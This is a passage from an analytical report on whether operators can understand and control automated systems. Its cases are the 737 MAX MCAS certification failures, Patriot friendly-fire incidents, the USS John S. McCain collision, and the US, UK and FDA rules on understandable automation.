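Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. It warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and listed the signs. Crews were to follow the existing runaway stabiliser procedure, set the trim switches to cutout and leave them there. The order did not name MCAS, but it gave the Ethiopian crew guidance that the Lion Air crews had lacked.

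Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The captain's column shook, speed and altitude readings disagreed, and a general caution alert came on. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds, which the captain only partly reversed. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS acted again. He fully reversed this second command, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

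This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric motor the pilots needed to correct the trim. They had only the hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed rises and the stabiliser moves further out of trim. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was accelerating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the standard training course did not specifically teach pilots how speed affects the force needed on the wheel.

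About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up commands from the thumb switches. The commands could work only if someone had restored electric trim, probably because the crew could not turn the trim wheel by hand. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

### The four-second pilot

Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots in hazard assessments for all its models. The NTSB lists four: pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure; doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength; they would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for instance by retrimming; and they would follow the procedures they had memorised. All four were consistent with FAA rules and flight-test guidance.

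The guidance also supplied a reaction time, commonly one second to recognise a failure and three more to respond. In four seconds MCAS would move the stabiliser by

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

The three-second figure dates back at least to 1968 guidance on autopilots, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots used it as the time to wait before correcting a failure they knew was coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that manufacturers seemed to be using it to predict how quickly airline pilots would react to an unexpected failure. The team found no study that supported the figure. In FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds and sometimes minutes to respond to malfunctions. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event.

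Based on these assumptions about how pilots would respond, Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major". The rules allow a single failure to cause a major condition but not a catastrophic one, so the classification let Boeing rely on one sensor without a second source of information.

For less usual flight conditions, Boeing rated an MCAS failure "hazardous", with a limit of one in ten million. It reached this figure by assuming that an aircraft would be in those conditions a thousandth of the time:

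1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The system itself could therefore fail a thousand times as often as the limit alone would allow. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the factor of a thousand came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was never meant for this calculation.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor fault that triggered it in the accidents. The pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. They did not have to deal with the shaking column and conflicting instrument readings that the accident crews faced. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots.

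Boeing also reasoned that repeated MCAS commands were no worse than one, because the crew would retrim fully after each. But if a busy pilot reversed only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree command, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of trim after five commands, the same as after a single command that the pilot did not correct at all.

A separate analysis of angle-of-attack faults might have caught the problem, but it covered only the worst combination, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. Nobody used the analysis to examine what MCAS would do with a false reading from one sensor, the fault that occurred on both accident flights.

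### Section 25.1302 and why it missed MCAS

The FAA already had a rule on whether crews can understand and control their equipment. Section 25.1302 of its airworthiness standards, adopted in 2013, covers equipment that pilots use from their seats. For each item, alone and in combination with the others, the manufacturer must show that qualified, trained pilots can safely perform all the tasks that go with its intended function. The table compares the rule's clauses with MCAS as Boeing delivered it.

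| Clause | Requirement | MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Controls and information | Pilots have the controls and information their tasks require | Pilots could interrupt it or cut it off, but nothing told them it was operating |
| (b) Presentation | Controls and information are clear, and usable as quickly as the task demands; pilots can see the effects of their own actions where safety requires it | Nothing showed that releasing the trim switch started a five-second countdown |
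| (c)(1) Behaviour | Behaviour that matters in operation is predictable and unambiguous | It depended on flap position, autopilot status and a sensor reading that many cockpits did not display |
| (c)(2) Intervention | Pilots can intervene in a way that suits the task | The thumb switches gave brief relief; the cutout switches also removed electric trim |
| (d) Error management | As far as practicable, pilots can manage the errors to be expected in service | A crew that used the cutout switches before retrimming had only the hand wheel left |

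Clause (d) excludes some errors, including skill errors in manual flying and malicious acts. It calls for ways to notice an error, reverse it or limit its effects, but does not require designers to prevent every error.

The FAA accepts evidence of compliance ranging from a statement that the equipment resembles an approved design, through written descriptions and engineering analysis, to trials with pilots in a simulator or aircraft. Manufacturers should provide more evidence for features that are novel, complex or closely tied to other systems. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed because the two versions differed in important ways.

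MCAS would probably have failed an assessment under clause (c). But Boeing did not identify MCAS as something that had to comply with the rule, so nobody assessed it or designed human factors tests for it. This omission is partly excusable because the rule applies to equipment intended for the crew's use, and MCAS had no switch or display of its own. Under that reading, however, the rule would exempt the automatic functions that pilots are least likely to know about.

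The FAA's process for certifying modified aircraft also narrowed the inquiry. Under its changed product rule, a manufacturer that updates an approved design can often apply the latest standards only to the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The MAX updated a design first certified in 1967. Its certificate listed section 25.1302 without exceptions, which implied that the whole aircraft complied, but Boeing and the FAA had applied that section only in part.

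The angle-of-attack sensors were not new and no change affected them, so they were not reviewed again. But MCAS had made a fault in them far more dangerous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certification also cover unchanged parts that can affect new or changed ones.

Boeing also obtained exceptions from the newest rules on crew alerts. It argued that differences between the MAX and the previous 737 might confuse pilots. It assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the older model, but the first officer of the Ethiopian flight had started flying the MAX without first flying the older model.

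### Would telling the pilots have been enough?

Pilots who knew about MCAS would have had a better chance, especially on Lion Air 610. They could have left the flaps out, or recognised the repeated trimming and used the cutout switches. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that information about MCAS and its failures was critical for pilots. The head of the Indonesian investigation, quoted by The Phnom Penh Post, said the airline's staff had worked with the information they were given and that "everything points back to the manufacturer".

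The crew of the previous Lion Air flight stopped the trimming without having heard of MCAS, so supporters of Boeing's assumptions can cite them as proof that the existing procedure worked. But that crew had a third pilot to watch the aircraft, and the NTSB found that even their response did not match what Boeing had assumed.

Three crews faced this fault and two crashed. If crews failed only once in 100 times, the chance of at least two failures in three flights would be about 3 in 10,000. These flights are strong evidence that Boeing's assumption was wrong, although three flights, two of them on the same aircraft, cannot establish the true rate.

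The Ethiopian crash comes closest to testing whether disclosure alone is enough. The crew had the FAA's warning and apparently used the switches it specified. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, in 2022. According to the summary in SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the report found that the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training, neither of which they had.

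Flightradar24 reported that the NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. The NTSB (2023) accused the Ethiopian investigators of paying too little attention to human performance. It agreed that MCAS was a cause but said the crew could have recovered by following the procedures then in force. John Lauber, a former NTSB member quoted in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, said investigators should have looked more closely at why the crew failed to take meaningful action.

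The aircraft was probably recoverable for a time, because the crew could have reduced thrust and trimmed fully before using the cutout switches. The FAA's order noted that electric trim could relieve the forces on the column first. But the crew would have had to do several things in the right order within a few minutes, while the column shook and the instruments disagreed. Simulator practice might have prepared them for that, but a written warning did not.

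Asking whether a perfect crew could have saved the flight is a poor way to judge the design. The NTSB noted in 2019 that experts generally want aircraft systems to limit the consequences of human error. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing broke its own instructions, which called for removing a hazard, or adding protective features or warnings, before relying on pilots.

### The redesign and the new training

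Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The FAA (2022) identified the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's authority as safety issues, and Boeing changed all three.

MCAS now compares the two sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The readings differed by about 20 degrees on Lion Air 610 and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, so the revised MCAS would not have activated on either. If both sensors agree on a high angle, MCAS acts once instead of repeatedly. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total, so that a pilot can always hold the aircraft level with the column alone. The flight control computers now check each other and stop faulty trim commands that have other causes.

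These changes protect the aircraft even if its pilots have never heard of MCAS. They do not silence a false stall warning or correct false speed readings, so a crew with a bad sensor still has to deal with confusing information.

The other changes aim to improve pilots' understanding. The manual now covers MCAS, and a warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree now works on every MAX. Boeing had intended this from the start, but a software error limited the warning to aircraft with an optional display, which the Lion Air aircraft lacked. Boeing also revised several emergency checklists.

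The FAA required every MAX pilot to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again. The training covers MCAS, a runaway stabiliser, the hand wheel and the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. It lets pilots practise with the competing alarms that Boeing had left out of its own tests.

### The 2020 law and what the FAA has done

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have manufacturers of all large airliners recheck any safety assessment that assumes pilots will respond immediately and correctly, accounting for all the alerts that might go off at once. It also asked the FAA to develop sound methods for testing such assumptions, make manufacturers use them, and set standards for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts compete.

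Congress took up similar ideas in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about the design, purpose and failure modes of any system that changes an aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, as MCAS did. They must also report any handling problem that they need software to correct. Anyone who knowingly withholds or falsifies this information faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

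The law directed the FAA to require a safety assessment of significant design changes that considers their effect on the whole aircraft and uses realistic pilot reaction times. Manufacturers must supply the data behind their assumptions about pilot response. The law also requires evaluations by airline pilots with varying levels of experience because test pilots are not typical of the people who fly the aircraft in service, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review had pointed out.

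Another provision barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems help crews decide what to deal with first. This threatened two MAX versions still awaiting approval. Congress exempted them in late 2022, on condition that Boeing equip the whole MAX fleet with an additional, calculated angle-of-attack value and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The third value can help show which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong, and silencing a false stall warning stops the control column from shaking, which removes a distraction.

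By 2026 the FAA had put two of the larger reforms into effect through rules it adopted in 2024. One requires aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and controlling hazards. The other updates the rule on system safety assessments. An advisory group had recommended that update in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to speed it up. The guidance issued with the second rule still does not require manufacturers to measure how often crews make mistakes.

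## Patriot batteries, the USS John S. McCain and military requirements

Armed forces largely approve their own equipment, without an outside regulator like the FAA or the NRC to decide whether a crew can understand a weapon or a warship's controls. The American and British defence ministries have written their own requirements. Two accidents help show the problems those requirements would have to address. In 2003 crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, accepted false identifications and shot down friendly aircraft. In 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain thought their steering had failed when it was working, and the ship collided with a tanker.

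### How the Patriot mistook a Tornado for a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The system's computer classified each track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. They covered the many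 types available worldwide instead of the threat known from Iraq, and a Tornado descending to land met them.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, which their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

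The crew needed to know when the classification was unreliable in order to doubt the symbol. A friendly aircraft descending towards them with an IFF set that was not working would look like a missile, at least for a while. Their training had not prepared them for this. The inquiry found that they were fully trained, but to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

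The crew also had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simple form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Their equipment for the encrypted form, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado did not answer it.

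The Tornado's crew also misunderstood their situation. The inquiry concluded that their IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display. The crew could use the procedures for returning without IFF only if they knew it had failed. The reviewing commander recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check with a controller after take-off.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement and the routes for returning aircraft. It did not establish that better training alone would have saved the Tornado. A working IFF reply would have prevented the engagement whatever the Patriot crew believed. The inquiry also judged that the classification criteria should have been much tighter, a remedy that likewise does not depend on the crew's understanding.

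### Trusting the system in crowded skies

In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* recounts a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter bombed the radar.

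The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's operating protocol in the Iraq war was "largely automatic" and that operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

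If the software mistook one friendly flight in 5,000 for an attacking missile, it would raise about 8 false alarms over 41,000 flights, alongside 9 real ones. A crew that always believed it would be wrong nearly half the time. If the enemy fired 900 missiles instead of 9, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be false. To decide how far to trust an alarm, a crew therefore needs to know how many friendly aircraft and how many missiles are in the air, as well as the software's error rate.

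The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix Mode 4, which had performed very poorly in the war and in many exercises, and to give batteries better information from other radars. Without that information, more operator control would have done little to protect the Tornado, because the battery's crew would have had few grounds for rejecting the computer's label.

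Making Patriot crews wait for confirmation might have saved three airmen, but it might also have let a missile through. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

### How the McCain's crew lost track of the steering

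At 5:24 a.m. on 21 August 2017, the McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The NTSB found no malfunction in the steering or propulsion.

The destroyer's touch-screen controls, part of a system built by Northrop Grumman, let sailors steer and set propeller speed from several stations. Two of these, the helm and the lee helm, were next to each other on the bridge. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moved from one station to another only if sailors at both acted. In backup manual mode, sailors at any station could take over steering without action at another, so that the ship could still be steered if an attack destroyed the bridge.

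The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, often ordered backup mode. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, describe months of false alarms that made him distrust the automated functions. He wanted more direct control in crowded waters, and two other captains had told him they felt the same. But he did not realise that backup mode removed the safeguard against an accidental transfer.

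Shortly before the collision, Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to control course and speed at the same time. He ordered the helmsman to keep steering and a second sailor, at the lee helm, to take over speed control. During the change, steering control also moved to the lee helm. The NTSB thought someone at the lee helm had probably taken it by mistake, although the sailors involved denied this.

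The Diplomat (2017) reports that the helmsman of the USS John S. McCain had been holding the rudder 1 to 4 degrees to the right against the current. When control of steering moved to another station, the rudder went to the centre and the ship began to drift left. The helmsman turned the wheel, but the ship did not respond, and at 5:20:39, three minutes and 19 seconds before the collision, he called out a loss of steering. His screen and the other sailor's both showed which station had control, but only in a small box of green text slightly larger than ordinary word-processor type, and neither sailor noticed.

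The crew had to transfer speed control separately for each of the ship's two propeller shafts. The two throttles were normally "ganged", so that moving one moved the other, but the transfer separated them. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman therefore slowed only the left propeller. The right propeller kept running at close to its earlier speed and pushed the bow further left. Sanchez saw that the rudder was at zero and could not understand why the ship was turning.

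The crew could have regained steering by pressing a large red button at the helm, which took control back from every other station. The NTSB judged that pressing it at once would probably have avoided the collision, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. But many of the crew, including the helmsman, believed that the button sent steering to the emergency station at the back of the ship. The officer of the deck, who was running the watch, skipped this step of the emergency procedure because she thought the system was already in backup manual mode. The button's official name, "emergency-override-to-manual", refers to a mode and doesn't indicate that pressing the button also returns steering to the helm.

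Sailors at the emergency station took control with their own red button at 5:23:01. Someone on the bridge, intending to help, then pressed the button there, which returned control to the bridge. The emergency station regained control at 5:23:27, about half a minute before the collision. During these transfers the rudders briefly swung hard left, because the angle set at the emergency station did not match the one the bridge had ordered.

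### Untrained sailors, missing instructions

The helmsman had joined the Navy six months earlier and had steered the ship alone six times. He told Miller and colleagues that he had "no clue" what many of the functions on the screen did. The lee helmsman and the petty officer supervising both sailors were on loan from a cruiser that did not have the touch-screen system.

All three held the required qualifications. *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's online digest of the Navy and NTSB reports, points out that the McCain's version of the qualification did not require anyone to demonstrate a transfer of steering or speed control between stations. The captain signed the supervising petty officer's qualification card on the day he came aboard. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to move steering from one bridge station to another, nor did the technical manual explain what the "ganged"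 indicator meant.

Fatigue added to the confusion, since the 14 people on watch had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous 24 hours. Soule notes that on a similar destroyer, NTSB investigators could see the propeller displays from almost anywhere on the bridge, yet on the McCain nobody noticed the mismatch for more than a minute. The crew were looking for a steering fault and had no reason to check the propellers.

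The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. A Navy spokesman told Miller and colleagues that the system had not played a major role and blamed human error compounded by complacency and overconfidence. That account is hard to accept, since the system's normal mode would have required both stations to agree to the transfer, and Sanchez had left that mode because he had come to distrust the system after its false alarms.

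The Navy nevertheless prosecuted the chief petty officer who trained the bridge crew, partly for failing to "gain a proper understanding" of the system. He had received between 30 minutes and an hour of instruction on it himself. Both he and Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. A Navy review had found that the system had "known vulnerabilities" in shifting steering and thrust. The chief had a duty to understand the controls, but the Navy had not given him the training or documents he needed to do so.

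### Why the Navy went back to levers

In August 2019, a news release reproduced in Professional Mariner's *Navy reverting to physical throttles on destroyers after McCain collision* announced that destroyers would begin returning to physical throttles and a traditional helm within 18 to 24 months. Sailors had overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls in a survey. Their preference does not prove that they make fewer mistakes with such controls, but the NTSB gave a reason to expect it when it said, in a passage quoted by Task & Purpose, that physical throttles give "immediate and tactile feedback". A sailor who pulls back one of two levers can see and feel that the other has not moved, without knowing what "ganged" means.

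The Navy planned to refit 32 existing destroyers over about seven years and to build new ones with the levers. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, put the touch screens in the "'just because you can doesn't mean you should' category", according to TechSpot's *The US Navy is replacing touchscreen controls with mechanical versions*.

Levers do not show which station has the steering, the first thing the McCain's crew got wrong. To prevent that mistake, the Navy relied on simpler screens and better-prepared crews. It told every destroyer captain to assign steering and speed to different sailors, as Sanchez had been trying to do, and later made captains certify that their crews could transfer control between stations. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* recommended that sailors demonstrate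 this skill. According to GlobalSpec, it also recommended applying ASTM F1166, an established standard for human factors in ship design.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on understandable weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current text dates from 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

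For both kinds, the directive requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators". For example, the interface can clearly indicate which actions the operators need to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and include clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

The earlier version, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), already required readily understandable interfaces but gave no example, and it required "traceable" feedback, which the 2023 version changed to "transparent". The 2023 version also requires a weapon's technology and data to be "explainable by relevant personnel", who must also be able to inspect and audit them. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, links this addition to the rise of deep learning, whose results are often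 hard to explain. Under this wording, a weapon could comply without producing any explanations itself, provided the relevant staff could explain its technology. Those staff need not include the operator.

The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained to use appropriate human judgement over the use of force. They must set up and periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. This training requirement comes closest to addressing the gap in the Patriot crews' training.

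Senior officials review many autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Only the second review includes a specific check that the interface is readily understandable. By then a confusing interface is expensive to change, and the reviewers may be tempted to accept more training instead of a redesign. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

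### The British principle and JSP 936

In June 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles for AI. Under one of them, "Understanding", AI-enabled systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers must build in ways to make this possible. The Ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turns the principles into instructions for projects, using "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones.

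JSP 936 requires projects to identify each group that deals with the AI and work out how much that group needs to understand. Projects must also define the AI's intended operating conditions and communicate them to operators. But most of the steps that would produce understanding are only recommended. Projects "should" provide suitable mechanisms for it and "should" design interfaces that let users understand the system's behaviour. The 2022 principle had made such mechanisms compulsory.

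The Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be impossible to explain how a machine-learning system reached a particular decision, and in that case it relies on testing to establish the system's overall performance and risk. This is reasonable for deciding whether to buy a system, but an operator can learn little from an average about the case on the screen. JSP 936 partly makes up for this in its training guidance, which calls it essential to include unusual cases that strain both the operator and the AI and force a return to other ways of working, so that users learn when to trust the system. A course built on that guidance would have shown the Patriot crews some false alarms.

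Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and its board must send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence, to one of the department's most senior officials. Projects with higher ethical risks need approval at higher levels, up to ministers in exceptional cases. A project that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it if the project team assesses and manages the added risk. The cover note calls JSP 936 in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

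The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on putting responsible AI into practice, still refers readers to the 2022 policy. In April 2026, AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, included the 2023 text of the American *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* and the British *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*. JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026, so its wording may have changed since.

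### What "readily understandable" and "trained" would have to mean

Neither ministry's text sets a test for understandability. Directive 3000.09 does not govern a ship's steering, but its requirements can reasonably be tried on the McCain's controls. The controls would fail the requirement for clear procedures, because there was no written procedure for transferring steering control. It is harder to judge whether they would meet the requirement for feedback on status. The screen did show who had control, so a reviewer with a checklist could have passed it, but two sailors looking at their screens in an emergency missed that information.

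A better test would put sailors at the helm and lee helm, transfer steering control to another station without warning, and time how long they take to find and regain it. "Readily" should be defined as a time limit based on the hazard. The McCain's crew had just over three minutes, but a designer might allow 20 seconds in a crowded strait. The testers should also ask the sailors to predict what the red button does before anyone presses it. If 59 crews all passed, the Navy could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one crew in 20 would fail. Testing that many crews is feasible because the Navy planned to install the system on more than 60 destroyers.

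The Patriot's problem would be harder to detect in a test. Its symbol was clear, and the crew correctly took it to mean that the computer had judged a missile was coming, but the computer was wrong. A test would have to include friendly aircraft that resemble missiles, to measure how often crews hold fire, and enough missile attacks to identify crews who hold fire too often. Experiments on transparency displays suggest that showing the computer's reasons might help, but only if the crew have independent information to compare them with, which this battery mostly lacked.

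Some definitions of "trained" can excuse a bad interface. If the word means that operators hold the required qualification, the McCain's sailors were trained and the interface was inadequate. If it means that operators have had enough training to understand the interface, no interface can be found inadequate, because any confusion proves that the training was too short. A reviewer can avoid this circular reasoning by having the service first state how many hours of training operators will get and what it will cover, then test people who have had only that training. An interface that takes a month's course to learn is acceptable if every sailor gets that course, but not if the person who teaches them gets only an hour of training.

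Training can also teach operators the wrong lesson. The Patriot crew had completed their training, which taught them to trust the system. Certifying that operators are trained would not have revealed this, so reviewers need to examine what the training leads operators to do when the system is wrong.

### When there is no time to think

One objection to all these requirements is that understanding is useless to someone with only seconds to decide. A Patriot crew with one minute could not work through the classification criteria, estimate the number of friendly aircraft nearby and telephone a neighbouring battery. If the missile was real, hesitating could kill them. On this view, requiring the crew to understand the weapon mainly gives others someone to blame.

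People have to understand the weapon before it is deployed, and much of that work is not the crew's job. Someone who knew both the Patriot's classification criteria and Iraq's weapons could have narrowed the criteria. Planners who knew where the batteries were could have rerouted returning aircraft. Instructors could have drilled crews on a friendly aircraft with a failed IFF set until they recognised the pattern. A crew with that practice might have noticed within a minute that the track matched the published speed and height for aircraft returning to a nearby base, as the Tornado's did. The McCain's crew needed to know only what the red button did, and could have acted on that in a second.

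This reply is sound as long as the weapon is used in the conditions people prepared for. The Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but the battery in Kuwait fought without its communications equipment or its Mode 1 codes. The US Department of Defense requires the services to watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests, which would help if the results reached crews in time. Even with preparation, a hurried approval is not an independent check. If the crew will almost always accept the computer's label, designers should claim little or no credit for operator action and make the label reliable enough on its own.

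Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response to failures that develop in seconds, or not building the process at all. This advice is harder to follow with an air-defence weapon than with a chemical plant, because shutting down a plant usually makes it safe, while holding fire is safe only if the target is friendly.

Work done before deployment therefore matters most for defensive weapons that give their crews the least time to react. Yet Directive 3000.09 exempts many of these weapons from the two senior reviews. The exemption covers weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects such as missiles rather than people. The directive does not name the Patriot, but the description appears to fit a battery defending itself against an anti-radiation missile. The directive still requires exempt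 weapons to have an understandable interface and their operators to be trained in the weapons' limits, but the service that wants the weapon is mainly responsible for enforcing these requirements.

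## Clinical software in the United States and the clinician's ability to check it

In the United States, whether the government regulates a piece of medical software can depend on whether a clinician can check its advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016, Congress removed some of this software from the legal definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. A program that recommends treatments to doctors can now fall outside device regulation if, among other things, the doctors can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Its developer can then sell it without the FDA's permission.

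A developer can still sell software that fails this test, but only as a medical device. For riskier devices, the developer must give the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness before the first sale. The law thus lets the clinician's check replace the regulator's for software that passes. In aviation terms, Congress gave credit for operator action, which is justified only if clinicians catch bad advice.

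### The four criteria

The guidance now in force, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out how the agency applies the law. Software escapes regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
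3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about an individual patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, which makes software that analyzes it a device. The third criterion covers only software for healthcare professionals, so software for patients and their carers remains regulated.

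The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. They should identify its inputs and explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. Clinicians should be able to tell whether the development and test data came from patients like their own, and for which groups the software performs poorly or remains untested. For each patient, the software should also flag missing or unexpected data. With this information, a clinician would know roughly how the software works, what it did in a given case and where it becomes unreliable.

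The fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a program can meet it even if busy clinicians never review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA notes that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. Since the agency does not review excluded software before sale, developers largely judge this for themselves. The health secretary can bring a type of software back under regulation after finding it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. By contrast, England's National Health Service asks for a clinical safety case whether or not the software is a device.

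### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

The FDA interpreted the law strictly in the September 2022 version of *Clinical Decision Support Software*. A program that gave a single answer failed the third criterion because it directed clinicians instead of supporting them. Risk scores for a particular disease and alerts about urgent problems both counted as single answers. The FDA's reason was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. The agency expected this bias to be stronger when the user saw one answer instead of a list, and when there was little time to think.

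The 2022 version was also stricter than the draft before it. According to the National Law Review, the FDA dropped its plan to treat one category of software leniently. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute.

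The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, and reissued the new text on 29 January with a minor correction about urgent decisions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), compares the old and new versions and finds the largest changes in the treatment of software that gives a single answer. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This leniency also covers some risk scores, such as a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will regulate the program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA has not set a boundary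 between these two cases and can withdraw its leniency at any time.

The FDA now assesses software for urgent decisions mainly under the fourth criterion. It considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation in these cases, so the software is a device no matter how well that basis is explained. Such software was already regulated, so this changes the FDA's reasoning more than the outcome.

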